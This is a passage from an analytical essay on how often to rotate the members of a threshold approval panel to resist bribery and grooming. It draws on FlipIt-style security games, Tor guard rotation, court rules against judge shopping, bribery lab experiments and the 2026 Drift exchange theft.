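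If the defender moves at regular intervals and the attacker can find out when the last move was, the attacker can move immediately after each one and keep control almost all the time. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) also considers attackers who can watch what the defender does. An office panel's attacker can do this, since a change of members is hard to hide. Van Dijk and colleagues propose random intervals, with the next move equally likely at every moment, so that knowing when the last move was doesn't help to predict the next.

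Ending terms at random backfires when a panel takes time to groom. If random terms still average three months, about 14% of them last more than six. Under the four-stage model, random timing raises the attacker's chance of capturing a panel before its term ends from 2.3% to about 17%, though under the constant-rate model the chance falls slightly, from 31% to 29%. Random timing helps against an attacker who can strike instantly and wants to know when, but the occasional long term benefits an attacker who needs months. An organisation that wants unpredictable terms should therefore end some early and never let any run past the limit.

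### FlipThem

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extended the game to several resources. In one version the attacker has to control all of them, and in the other it needs only one. The first corresponds to capturing a panel that must be unanimous, and the second to blocking such a panel.

Their results show that the defender should choose the timing to suit the attacker's goal. Take five resources, with both players moving at random times and at the same average rate on each. If the attacker needs all five, its share of the time depends on whether each player treats the resources separately:

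| Defender's moves | Attacker's moves | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One resource at a time | One resource at a time | 1/32, or 3.1% |
| One resource at a time | All five together | 1/6, or 17% |
| All five together | All five together | 1/2 |

When an attacker needs every resource, the defender can end its control by retaking any one of them, so the defender does best to spread its moves out. If the attacker needs only one resource, the defender has to retake them all to be safe, and should do so at the same time. In the paper's example, an organisation should change its cryptographic keys at different times if an attacker needs all of them and at the same time if any one is enough.

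The same holds for panel members with staged grooming. Suppose each member still serves three months, but the organisation replaces one of the five about every 18 days, as *Solida* does with its committee. Averaged over time, the chance that at least three members are captured falls from 0.27% to 0.02%, because the attacker has rarely had enough time with three current members. The chance peaks at 0.06% just before a replacement, compared with 2.3% on the last day of a term that all five members share.

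Staggering the terms is slightly worse if the panel must be unanimous, because one captured member can then block it. With staggered terms, at least one member is captured 18% of the time on average, compared with 16% if all five are replaced together. Staggered terms still look like the better choice for a 3-of-5 panel, where blocking also takes three people, because the gain against capture is much larger than this loss.

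### Threshold FlipThem

A 3-of-5 panel lies between the two versions of FlipThem. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart) covers an attacker who needs t of the n resources, where t is the threshold k in the running example. The attacker captures resources one at a time, at random times with average rate λ. The defender resets all of them together, also at random times, with average rate μ.

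The attacker is in control if it has made at least t captures since the last reset. Each event is a capture with probability λ/(λ + μ) and otherwise a reset. Looking back from any moment, the last t events must all have been captures, so the attacker's share of the time is

(λ/(λ + μ))ᵗ.

If the attacker captures one approver every six months on average and a panel lasts three months on average, the attacker captures the three approvers it needs before the term ends in (1/3)³, or 3.7%, of terms. Adding two more approvers makes no difference in this model if the attacker still needs three, because the formula doesn't include the panel's size.

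Leslie and colleagues also consider a defender who resets one randomly chosen resource at a time. The binomial formula for independent attempts then gives the share of time the attacker is in control, with λ/(λ + μ) in place of the success rate. Here λ is the rate at which the attacker captures each resource, and μ is the rate at which each is reset. If an approver takes six months on average to capture and serves three months on average, the ratio is 1/3, and the attacker holds at least three of the five approvers 21% of the time. Replacing all five together at random times, also every three months on average, would raise that to 29%, assuming the attacker works on all five at once.

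Costs then decide whether an attack is worthwhile. Let ρ be the attacker's cost of one capture divided by the defender's cost of a full reset, with each measured against what control is worth to that player. Leslie and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both sides keep playing only if

ρ < 1/(t − 1).

That means a capture costs less than half as much as a reset with a threshold of three, and less than a quarter as much with a threshold of five. The paper concludes that above this ratio the attacker gives up and the defender resets only at a very low minimum rate.

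That conclusion doesn't hold if the minimum is as low as in the paper's numerical examples. Suppose a reset costs as much as one month of control is worth and a capture costs 0.6 months, so that ρ is above 1/2 for a threshold of three. The paper's minimum is then one reset every 100 months. An attacker that captured one approver every ten months would control the panel (0.1/0.11)³, or 75%, of the time, and its captures would cost only 6% of the value of full control, so it would certainly come back.

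The rate that does keep the attacker out is easy to work out. If a capture costs the attacker a months of control, its net benefit is (λ/(λ + μ))ᵗ − aλ. Writing λ as xμ, this is positive only if xᵗ⁻¹/(1 + x)ᵗ is greater than aμ. The left side is largest when x = t − 1. The attacker therefore can't profit at any speed if the average term, 1/μ, is no longer than

a × tᵗ/(t − 1)ᵗ⁻¹.

| Approvers the attacker needs | Longest average term at which no attack pays, if a capture costs one month of control |
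|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 month |
| 2 | 4.0 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months |
| 4 | 9.5 months |
| 5 | 12.2 months |

Leslie and colleagues give a stricter limit, which they describe as very conservative. For a threshold of three, it is 5.3 months. Under both calculations, a higher threshold lets the organisation rotate its panel less often.

The paper also has a computer choose n and t for the defender. When any threshold is allowed, the best choice is to make the attacker need every resource. For an approver panel, this would mean requiring unanimity. But the result comes from a game without blocking, where an attacker who holds one resource fewer than the threshold does no harm. On a real panel with a 5-of-5 rule, that attacker could block every approval. When the threshold had to be less than half of n, the defender needed more resources to compensate, and in some cases did best not to defend at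 all.

Some approvers are harder to win over than others. In *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem*, Leslie and colleagues let costs differ between resources and derive a condition for the case in which the attacker needs all of them. If ρⱼ is the cost ratio for resource j, the attacker drops out once the sum of ρⱼ/(1 + ρⱼ) reaches 1. Each term is below 1 however hard that resource is to capture, so in this model even an incorruptible approver can't make the attacker drop out alone. Two approvers with cost ratios of 1 are enough, as are five with ratios of 1/4. As in the single-cost game, this result describes an equilibrium, and the defender still has to keep replacing people.

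### Where the games do not fit people

The most obvious difference is that a move in FlipIt takes effect at once, though some versions add delays. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes Cheat-FlipIt, in which a player can pretend to take a resource and gain control only later. Laszka and colleagues mention earlier work in which the defender's moves are visible and the attacker's take time, which is closer to grooming a publicly named panel. The main versions of FlipThem and Threshold FlipThem keep instant moves, so their recommended reset rates can't be used as term lengths. The example of random terms showed that a delay can reverse the advice.

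The games also reward players for how long they hold control. This suits an attacker who reads someone's email every day, and van Dijk and colleagues contrast such persistent control with a one-time mission. An attacker who wants a single harmful approval, such as a payment, needs to control the panel only for a moment, so the relevant figure is the share of terms in which it gains control at any point. When the defender moves every 3 months and the attacker every 6, that share is 50%, although the attacker controls the resource only 25% of the time.

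Neither side is likely to know the other's costs. Leslie and colleagues simulated players who instead learn by repeatedly choosing the best response to the opponent's average move rate so far. When the game had an equilibrium in which both sides stayed active on every resource, the players converged on it. When it had none, their behaviour was unstable. These players could count each other's moves, but an organisation sees only the attempts that someone reports, so it would tend to underestimate how often the attacker moves.

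The assumption that does the most to flatter rotation is that a reset removes the attacker completely. A new password is unknown to everyone who had stolen the old one. A new approver comes from the same pool as the last, and may already be captured. Suppose 12 of the 60 people in the pool are captured when the organisation draws a panel for three months, and the attacker then grooms the other members under the four-stage model. It may start with three votes, or with one or two and win over the rest during the term. Its overall chance is

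0.050 + 0.209 × 0.370 + 0.428 × 0.100 + 0.314 × 0.023 = 0.178.

To find the attacker's chance of capturing the panel, add the chance that the draw gives it at least three captured members to its chances of succeeding after drawing two, one or none. Each of those is the chance of that draw multiplied by the chance of capturing the members the attacker still needs. The total is 18%, compared with 2.3% if every new panel started with no captured members and 5.0% if the attacker did no grooming after the draw.

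Departing members also go back to the pool. If the attacker grooms all five during each three-month term, an average of 0.7 newly captured people return when the term ends, along with others who are partly groomed. Barring members from serving again for a year or two would keep these people off the next few panels, but it would also shrink the pool.

Some people, such as the administrator who prepares the requests, stay in place through every change of panel. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds such an insider to FlipIt. The insider, who may be malicious, bribed or careless, steals or leaks a fraction of whatever the defender holds but never takes control of the resource. Since the loss is proportional to the time the defender is in control, resets can't remove it, and each reset is worth less to the defender. An administrator who tells the attacker the names of the next panel could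 do more damage, because the attacker could then start persuading its members before the official announcement.

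## When does drawing new panels more often raise the risk?

Each new draw gives the attacker another chance to get enough of its people onto the panel. If the attacker holds 12 of the 60 people in the pool, 5.0% of draws produce a captured panel. An organisation that draws a panel every month takes that risk 12 times a year, compared with once for an annual draw.

If each draw produces a captured panel with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one captured panel in R draws is

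1 − (1 − p)ᴿ.

With p = 0.05 and R = 12, this is 1 − 0.54, or 46%. The figures below assume 12 captured people in either pool and an attacker that does nothing after the draw.

| New panel every | Draws in a year | Pool of 60 | Pool of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 5.0% | 0.70% |
| Quarter | 4 | 18.5% | 2.8% |
| Month | 12 | 46% | 8.0% |
| Week | 52 | 93% | 30% |

The table covers an attacker that needs only one approval, such as for a single large payment. An attacker that wants lasting control gains nothing from frequent draws, because it captures 5% of panels on average and so controls the panel for about 0.6 months a year, however long each panel serves. With yearly panels, it has control for the whole of one year in 20, while with monthly panels it has control for at least one month in nearly half of all years.

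Real draws may not be independent. If nobody may serve twice in a year, 12 monthly panels use all 60 people exactly once. The attacker still captures 0.6 panels a year on average, but is less likely to capture several in the same year, so the chance of capturing at least one rises from 46% to 52%.

The organisation also doesn't know how many people are captured, so using an average p in the formula overstates the risk. If the number is equally likely to be 6 or 18, the average p is 8.0%, which gives a risk of 63% over twelve draws. The correct figure is 46%, the average of the risks for 6 captured people (6.3%) and 18 (86.5%).

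### Asking again after a refusal

If an organisation draws a new panel for every request, the attacker chooses R, because it can resubmit a refused request and get five new people. It needs 20 submissions on average for approval, and 14 give it a better than even chance.

Refusals cost the attacker nothing unless somebody follows them up. Let v be the chance that a refusal leads to an investigation that ends the attack. An attacker that keeps resubmitting then succeeds with probability

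p / (p + (1 − p) × v).

The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 34% if one refusal in ten leads to such an investigation and 9.5% if half do. If nobody investigates refusals, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually.

Courts that assign judges at random have the same problem, which lawyers call judge shopping. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Rule 3.1 Assignment of Cases; Related Cases, Refiled, Dismissed and Remanded Cases* sends a case that someone drops and refiles back to the judge who first received it. The lawyers must disclose the earlier case on a cover sheet. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Proposed Amendment to LRCiv 3.7* adds that two cases count as the same if they involve similar claims and share at least some plaintiffs and some defendants.

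An office would need a different test, because an attacker with several accounts can change the name on a request and an AI system can keep rewording it. A test that compares what the requests would do, such as which account would get the money, is harder to evade.

Both court rules cover cases that the parties withdrew, and an office rule should too. Otherwise an attacker that can see who is on the panel will withdraw its request before the vote and try again. It can be hard to tell whether a withdrawal is an abuse. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'*, a judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers who had dropped two lawsuits after the cases came before him. Maher (2026) reported in *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules* that two sanctioned lawyers had asked an appeals court to throw out the sanctions,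 arguing that the judges were trying to rewrite the rules of civil procedure.

Sending a resubmission to the same panel keeps the chance of a captured draw at 5.0%, but the attacker now knows which five people it has to win over and has a reason to start persuading them. The rule also makes wrongful refusals permanent, so an attacker can block a legitimate request for good by blocking it on one panel.

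In the US court that approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, no single judge may hear an application that another judge of the court has denied, under Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The judge who denied it must immediately write down every reason. The government can take that record to a separate three-judge court of review, so a denial can be challenged, but only before a different and larger body.

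The same idea works well for a panel. Suppose a refused request may go once to an appeal panel of nine, drawn from the same 60 people, and six of the nine must approve it. With 12 captured people in the pool, 0.11% of such panels are captured, so the appeal raises the attacker's overall chance of success only from 5.0% to 5.1%. Using a second ordinary panel instead would raise it to 9.7%.

A refusal also has to bind later panels. The Arizona proposal assigns a judge at random if the original one is unavailable. In an office with monthly terms, the original panel is unavailable within weeks, so an attacker can resubmit once a month and have the 46% chance of success over a year without breaking any rule.

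A simple limit on retries can be hard to set. The Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, considered one to counter an attack in which an attacker forces a computer to keep making random choices until it picks a machine the attacker controls. The *Tor Vanguards Specification* explains that the developers decided against the limit because ordinary web pages may need several connections at once, other applications need even more, and it would have protected only one side of the connection. An office has fewer legitimate reasons to repeat a request, so a limit of one appeal is more practical there.

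### The stock of captured people

The running example has 12 captured people in the pool but hasn't yet explained why there should be 12. Suppose the attacker captures a people a month, and each stays captured for d months on average. The number rises until as many people lapse each month as the attacker gains, which happens when

captured people = a × d.

Little's law, from queueing theory, implies that an attacker who captures two people a month, for an average of six months each, will have an average of 12 captured people at a time in the long run. If captures lapse at a constant rate and the attacker starts with none, the expected number is 7.6 after six months and 10.4 after a year.

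If captures arrive at random, the stock also varies from month to month, typically by 3.5 people either way. This variation raises the average P(capture) from 5.0% to 6.0%.

Rotation doesn't appear in the formula because captured members go back to the pool when their term ends. To shrink the stock of captured people, an organisation can lower a or d. Halving either one leaves six captured people, which cuts P(capture) from 5.0% to 0.54% and the risk over 12 monthly draws from 46% to 6.3%. If the organisation instead finds and removes 10% of captured people each month, the stock settles at 2 / (1/6 + 0.1), or 7.5 people, and P(capture) at about 1.2%.

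How long a capture lasts depends on the method. A bribe may hold someone far longer than a single persuasive conversation does. If each capture lasts d = 24 months, an attacker who makes only one every two months still builds up a stock of 12.

Rotation can increase a if the list of eligible people is private but the names of each panel are public. With 60 eligible people and panels of five, one yearly panel reveals five names, while twelve monthly panels reveal 39 on average. The attacker can then approach anyone named.

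### Entry relays in the Tor network

Tor has faced this trade-off for two decades, with computers in place of people. It hides who is communicating with whom by passing each connection through three volunteer-run relays. The first relay sees the user's address and the last sees the destination, so an attacker who runs both can link the user to the destination.

The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* gives the risk of choosing fresh relays for every connection. An attacker with a share f of the network holds both ends of a given connection with probability F = f². After C connections, the probability that it has held both ends of at least one is 1 − (1 − F)^C, which is the redraw formula. For an attacker with 5% of the network, F is 0.25%, and the cumulative probability passes 50% after 277 connections. Tor uses each path for about ten minutes, so 277 connections take roughly 46 hours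 of use.

Tor responded by having each user choose a few entry relays, called guards, and keep them. Until the next change, users with a bad guard stay exposed to this attack and all others are safe from it. The original design gave each user three guards and replaced each after 30 to 60 days. The developer who chose that period recalls in the Tor Project's *Improving Tor's anonymity by changing guard parameters* that it "seemed like a very long time".

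The rotation period turned out to be too short. *Changing of the Guards* (Elahi, Bauer and colleagues, 2012) simulated 80,000 users with eight months of real network data and added one malicious guard after everyone had chosen honest ones. With rotation, each user was exposed to an average of 19 guards over the eight months. Without rotation the average was five, because users still had to replace guards that went offline. Within the first few months, about 14% of users had the malicious guard with rotation, compared with about 3% without it. The figure without rotation kept rising, though, and reached 10% by the end.

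The Tor Project's article describes a later simulation in which an attacker held 10% of guard capacity. Within six months, the attacker succeeded against over 80% of users who had three guards and rotated them every one to two months, but against less than 25% of users who kept a single guard. These setups differ in both the number of guards and how long users kept them, and the redraw formula can separate the two effects. Replacing three guards about every 45 days means about 15 choices in six months, which gives the attacker a 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79% chance of success, close to the simulated result. Replacing one guard at the same pace means five choices and a 41% chance. Never replacing it means one choice and a 10% chance, and offline guards account for the rest of the 25%. Having fewer guards and keeping them longer therefore both reduced the risk a great deal.

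In *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)*, Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues proposed keeping a single guard for nine months. In *The move to a single guard node*, Kadianakis and Hopper (2014) turned this into a formal proposal for nine to ten months and noted that nobody had analysed the effect of the longer period. In *Guard Sets for Onion Routing*, Hayes and Danezis (2015) showed that one long-term guard would be the best choice in a network where relays never failed or changed.

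The developers then argued about how long to keep each guard. In *Raise our guard rotation period, if appropriate*, one who signs as asn assumed that each change of guard carries an independent 5% chance of a bad result, so the chance of at least one bad result passes 50% after 14 changes. That takes about three years if the guard changes every two to three months, five and a half years if it changes every five months, and ten years if it changes every nine.

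arma (2015), in *Raise our guard rotation period, if appropriate*, replied that relays leave the network anyway, so safety doesn't grow in proportion to the planned period. arma's guess was that nine months would bring little more than five. The measurements by Dingledine and colleagues support the objection, since only 40% to 50% of guards were still available six or nine months after a user chose them. People also resign, fall ill and change jobs, so an office that plans two-year terms will make more draws than its schedule implies.

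### Attackers who pursue a chosen relay

So far the attacker has set up relays and waited for users to pick them. An attacker can also find out which relay somebody uses and then break into it, or threaten or bribe its operator. Keeping the same relay for longer helps this kind of attacker. *Raise our guard rotation period* (asn, 2015) reports a colleague's concern that a nine-month guard would make some attacks much more plausible, especially against websites reachable only through Tor, because an outsider can easily discover their guards.

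Jaggard and Syverson (2017), in *When The Man really is out to get you*, calculated how fast such discoveries accumulate. Suppose a group of c people meets m times over Tor, and each person's connection passes through one of the attacker's relays with probability B at each meeting. The attacker has then identified a guard for every member with probability

(1 − (1 − B)ᵐ)ᶜ.

With B at 10%, 60 meetings are enough to give the attacker a 90% chance against groups of up to 50 people.

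The same calculation applies to a panel whose membership is secret. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of revealing each member to the attacker, for example because a captured assistant sees some of the paperwork. After ten requests, the attacker has a 12% chance of knowing all five members, but a 77% chance of knowing at least three, which may be enough. After 20 requests, the chance of knowing at least three is 99%. A secret panel that handles many requests therefore needs a shorter term than one that handles few, or a limit on the number of requests it hears.

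Dingledine and colleagues also considered what a user gains by leaving a bad guard. If the user's habits never change, the attacker needs to observe the user only once, so the damage is permanent and rotation can only expose more users. If old information loses its value or the user takes up new private activities, leaving the bad guard protects the user's later activity. Similarly, a new panel cannot undo a payment that a captured panel has already approved, but it can still stop the next one.

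Current practice is a compromise that nobody has derived from a model. The Tor Project now suggests a guard lifetime of 120 days, one of the parameter values it describes as "chosen arbitrarily".

### Layers with different terms

The design in the Tor Project's *Full Vanguards* uses both slow and fast rotation for websites that stay online inside Tor for more than a month. It adds two layers of semi-permanent relays behind the guard. The site keeps each of its four second-layer relays for 30 to 60 days, and each of its six third-layer relays for 1 to 48 hours.

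An attacker tracing the site works inwards, from the third layer to the second and then to the guard. The third layer changes so fast that by the time an attacker has found a relay and put pressure on its operator, the site has probably stopped using it. The attacker therefore has to run many relays and wait for the site to pick one (a Sybil attack). The second layer changes so slowly that this wait would take too long, so the attacker has to compromise a relay instead, at a greater risk of being noticed.

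| Layer | Average time kept | 50% risk for a 1% attacker | For a 5% attacker | For a 10% attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 4 relays | 45 days | 2.2 years | 180 days | 90 days |
| Third, 6 relays | 31.5 hours | 15.75 days | about 4 days | 2.6 days |

These times follow from the redraw formula. A 1% attacker reaches 50% after 69 choices, which takes 18 changes of four relays or 12 changes of six. (The specification mistakenly prints nine changes for the third layer, but its 15.75 days is correct for 12.)

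An organisation could copy this by requiring approval from both a standing panel that serves for months and a new panel that it draws for each request. With 12 captured people in the pool, both panels are captured at the draw 0.25% of the time. Resubmission also becomes much less useful, because the standing panel stays the same. Twelve tries give the attacker a 2.3% chance of success (0.05 × 0.46), compared with 46% against the one-off panels alone. But ten people have to read every request, and blocking one becomes easier. An attacker needs to capture only one of the two panels to block a request, and its chance of doing so at the first draw rises from 5.0% to 9.7%.

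### The best length of term

An organisation with a single panel has to choose one term that balances both risks. Let h be the chance per month that the attacker captures a given sitting approver. Over a term of T months, that comes to about hT. A particular set of k members all fall with probability (hT)ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) such sets, so the chance of losing the panel to grooming is about C(n, k) × (hT)ᵏ. Adding the chance p that the panel was captured at the draw, and dividing by T, gives the monthly risk:

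p/T + C(n, k) × hᵏ × Tᵏ⁻¹.

The first part falls as terms get longer and the second rises, as long as k is at least 2. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−p/T² + (k − 1) × C(n, k) × hᵏ × Tᵏ⁻² = 0.

Multiplying by T² and rearranging gives the best term:

Tᵏ = p / ((k − 1) × C(n, k) × hᵏ).

For the 3-of-5 panel with an illustrative h = 0.02, a pool of 60 with 12 captured people gives T³ = 0.0499 / (2 × 10 × 0.000008) = 312, so T is 6.8 months. If the pool is 120 with the same 12 captured people, p is 0.00696, T³ is 43.5 and T is 3.5 months. Each draw is less risky when a smaller share of the pool is captured, so the organisation can draw more often.

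The best term is inversely proportional to h, so if the attacker works twice as fast, the term should be half as long. The best term is much less sensitive to p. With a threshold of three, an eightfold error in p changes it only by a factor of two. This tolerance is useful because nobody can count the captured people in a pool.

With a threshold of one, the second part of the monthly risk is n × h however long the term is, so each extra draw adds risk without reducing that part. A Tor user with a single guard is in roughly this position, which helps explain why Tor's developers moved towards keeping guards for longer.

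### Where the formula breaks

The formula counts panels that were captured at the draw and panels that the attacker won over entirely during the term. It leaves out panels captured partly before and partly during, which are the most common kind in the pool of 60. Take a six-month term. At a constant rate of 0.02 a month, the attacker captures a given sitting member with probability 1 − e^(−0.12) = 0.113. The draw may leave it needing none, one, two or three more members, so its overall chance is

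0.050 + 0.209 × 0.302 + 0.428 × 0.066 + 0.314 × 0.012 = 0.145.

The formula gives 0.050 + 10 × 0.12³, or 0.067, less than half as much. The table compares the two as monthly risks. For the full calculation, the monthly risk is −ln(1 − P)/T, where P is the chance that a panel is captured by the end of its term.

| Term | Pool of 60, formula | Pool of 60, full calculation | Pool of 120, formula | Pool of 120, full calculation |
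|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0% | 6.5% | 0.70% | 1.2% |
| 3 months | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.30% | 0.88% |
| 6 months | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| 9 months | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.73% | 1.2% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The best term moves from 6.8 to about 9 months for the pool of 60, and from 3.5 to about 3 months for the pool of 120. These shifts are small compared with the error in the risk itself, because most of the missing risk comes from panels that start with two captured members, and those panels add about the same risk per month whatever the term. The attacker wins the third vote on such a panel with probability of about 3hT. Multiplying by the 0.209 chance of starting with two captured members and dividing by T gives 0.209 × 3 × 0.02, or about 1.3% a month.

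In the full calculation, any term from 6 to 12 months gives nearly the same risk for the pool of 60. At the best term, the chance of at least one captured panel in a year is 26% for the pool of 60 and 10% for the pool of 120. Enlarging the pool therefore reduces the risk far more than fine-tuning the term, provided that the number of captured people stays at 12.

The formula fails for long terms. At 24 months it gives 10 × (0.02 × 24)³ = 1.1, which can't be a probability. The true chance of losing an initially uncaptured panel over that time is 29%. The formula is also wrong if h changes during the term, as it does when grooming has stages.

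No term length works well against a fast attacker. If the attacker wins over each sitting approver at a constant rate, taking six months on average, h is 0.167. The full calculation then gives a best term of about one month for the pool of 60, and even with that term the chance of a captured panel within a year is 92%.

The value of h should measure only the extra effort that the attacker puts into sitting members, because rotation helps only against that effort. In the pool of 60, an attacker that gains two people a month wins over about 4% of the 48 uncaptured people, whether or not they are on the panel, while others lapse. A panel that faces only this background pressure is as likely to be captured at any moment as a fresh one, so replacing it achieves nothing.

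The background pressure also limits how much long terms can reduce the risk, much as departing relays did in Tor. The p/T part of the formula treats a panel that serves for five years as a single draw, although its members keep being captured and lapsing like everyone else in the pool. At the rates in the example, a panel that nobody replaces or targets goes from two captured members to three about once every 38 months.

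## Has rotation worked against bribery and infiltration?

Governments rotated officials long before anyone modelled the practice. The Ottoman Empire did it to reduce corruption, and in 1998 Germany ordered rotation for federal posts especially exposed to bribery. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of evidence for customs services, cites a 2017 literature search that found no field studies of whether rotation works. Corrupt officials hide what they do, so nobody can count bribes before and after a change of staff. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory games.

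### Abbink's bribery game

Abbink tested the German policy in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). The experiment took place at the University of Bonn, and most participants were students. Each participant played 30 rounds as either a briber or an official. In each round, the briber could offer the official 1 to 9 talers, the game's currency, for a fee of 2 talers. The official could reject the bribe or accept it and receive three times its amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and a harmful one, which helped the briber and cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers.

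| What happens | Briber gets | Official gets | Each other participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| No bribe, harmful decision | 56 | 30 | −3 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, harmful decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |

Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be out of the game and lose everything they had earned. The instructions never mentioned bribery. Participants exchanged their talers for real money at the end.

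Abbink paired 54 participants at random in every round and compared them with 36 participants from an earlier experiment who kept the same partner throughout. With fixed partners, bribers offered 2.93 talers per round on average, and officials made the harmful decision 43.3% of the time. With random partners, the average offer was 1.65 talers, and officials made the harmful decision 14.3% of the time.

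Both differences were statistically significant, although the samples were small (18 fixed pairs and nine groups of six). The fixed pairs played in earlier sessions, so the two sets of participants may have differed in other ways, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. The random partners came from groups of only three bribers and three officials, so each briber met the same official about ten times without knowing it. Full rotation might have reduced bribery further.

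### Why changing partners reduced bribery

An official who takes a bribe of 6 talers gets 54 talers by then deciding honestly and 48 by favoring the briber. Cheating the briber leads to no later loss when partners are random, but a fixed partner may stop paying bribes. The official then loses 12 talers in each later round in which the briber would have kept paying, because a corrupt round earns the official 12 talers more than an honest round without a bribe.

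The briber has to guess what the official will do. A bribe of 6 talers gains the briber 12 if the official returns the favour and loses 8 if the official accepts the money and decides honestly. Leaving aside rejections and the small risk of disqualification, the bribe is worth offering only if the official returns the favour more than 40% of the time.

Participants behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Bribers with fixed partners offered 3.43 talers more after a harmful decision in their favour than after an honest one, while bribers with random partners offered 1.20 talers more. Officials with random partners were less likely to return the favour when they received an offer, but no more likely to reject it.

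If the overall rates of harmful decisions applied independently to each member of a 3-of-5 panel, rotation would cut P(capture) from 38% to 2.3%. But those rates include rounds in which nobody offered a bribe. With random partners, bribers made no offer in two-thirds of the rounds, so at most about 43% of offers led to a harmful decision (the overall rate of 14.3% divided by one-third). If an attacker still bribed all five members and each bribe succeeded at that 43% rate, it would capture the panel 37% of the time. Much of rotation's effect in the game came from bribers giving up, and an attacker with a lot to gain from one approval may keep trying.

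### Later experiments

U4 describes two later experiments whose results partly conflict with Abbink's on whose behaviour changes. Bühren (2020) ran a similar game in Germany and China. Rotation made officials less corrupt in both countries, but it discouraged bribers more in Germany than in China. Bühren attributes this difference to *guanxi*, a Chinese norm of strong mutual obligation, which may lead bribers to expect a favour in return even from an official they have never dealt with. The experiment didn't isolate that norm, so other differences between the two groups could also explain the result.

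Fišar and colleagues (2021) found that rotation did not change the share of bribers who made an offer, but officials accepted fewer of the bribes, and fewer led to harmful decisions. Abbink had instead found that rotation made offers smaller and rarer but did not change how often officials rejected them.

In the attacker-budget model, each offer is an attempt, and the official's response determines the success rate. Rotation that makes officials less willing to cooperate lowers every attacker's success rate, but rotation that only discourages offers does little against a determined attacker, who decides how many attempts to make. The result from Fišar and colleagues is therefore the more encouraging one for an approver panel, and Abbink's finding that officials returned fewer favours supports it.

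### Rotation in customs services

In real administrations, bribers can get around rotation in ways that the games leave out. U4 reports that Serbia rotated customs officials during the 1990s with little effect, because corrupt networks quickly adapted to the new border crossings. In the model, this corresponds to a pool in which the attacker already holds a large share.

Staff who run the rotation can undermine it too. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who knew from it which officials were working where. In Benin, customs officials paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the money. A random draw would prevent the second problem, provided that nobody can buy a place on the panel, but it would not protect against a leaked list of names.

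Bayar (2013), in an economic model that U4 summarises, shows how rotation can increase corruption. When officials move often, a single client may find it not worth the effort to get to know each new one. An intermediary who stays in place, such as a customs broker, can get to know each official once and sell the connection to many clients, which makes each corrupt deal cheaper. Bayar argues that frequent enough rotation would discourage intermediaries too. An approver panel might face the same problem from a consultant or supplier who works with every new panel.

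Other reports describe success. After Moldova's customs administration replaced 80% of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul in 2002, it said the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people who worked in customs, 70% agreed that rotation had increased revenue. Neither is a controlled comparison. The Moldovan figure covers a single week, when new staff may have been on their best behaviour, and the Kenyan figure measures opinion.

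### Attackers who do not need a favour returned

Changing partners works against bribery in these games because a briber has to trust the other person to keep their side of the deal. An attacker who deceives or genuinely convinces an approver doesn't need that trust. The approver thinks the request is legitimate and approves it as part of the job, whether or not the two will meet again. In the studies of AI persuasion described earlier, one conversation with a stranger was often enough to change someone's mind.

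Rotation can still help against these attackers if they need months to gain an approver's confidence, since the approver's term may end first. This mechanism differs from the one in the bribery games, and none of the experiments tested it, because the players couldn't talk to each other.

Some bribers don't need a lasting relationship either. Abbink points out that cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee over where to hold the Games, although the two sides had no further dealings after the vote. A briber can also replace trust with a threat, by keeping proof that the official took the money. The game allowed no threats, so it may make rotation look more effective than it would be in an office. As U4 notes, officials in the game also couldn't report bribes. Rotation may strengthen that protection, because a briber can't tell whether an unfamiliar official will report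 the offer.

### The Drift theft

The theft from the crypto exchange Drift on 1 April 2026 involved deception, long grooming and a change of panel shortly before the theft. Using Drift's most powerful controls required approval from the Security Council, a group of five signers. At the time of the theft, any two of them could approve a change, which took effect immediately.

Drift's account, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes at length, describes the grooming. In *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the blockchain security company BlockSec reconstructs the final weeks from public transaction records and Drift's official timeline.

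| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | People posing as a trading firm meet Drift contributors at a conference and set up a group chat | The Hacker News |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The group opens an investment product on Drift and deposits more than $1 million of its own money | The Hacker News |
| February to March 2026 | The group shares software with contributors, two of whom may have installed malicious code | The Hacker News |
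| 23 March | Records indicate that two of the five signers have approved the attackers' hidden requests | BlockSec |
| 27 March | Drift changes its signers, which cancels those approvals | BlockSec |
| 30 March | The attackers again have two approvals | BlockSec |
| 1 April | The attackers use the approvals to take control and empty Drift's accounts | BlockSec |

The attackers could store approvals because Drift's blockchain has a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, whereas an ordinary one would have expired within minutes. The signers apparently didn't understand what they were approving. Once in control, the attackers made Drift accept a worthless token as security for loans and withdrew real assets against it in about 12 minutes.

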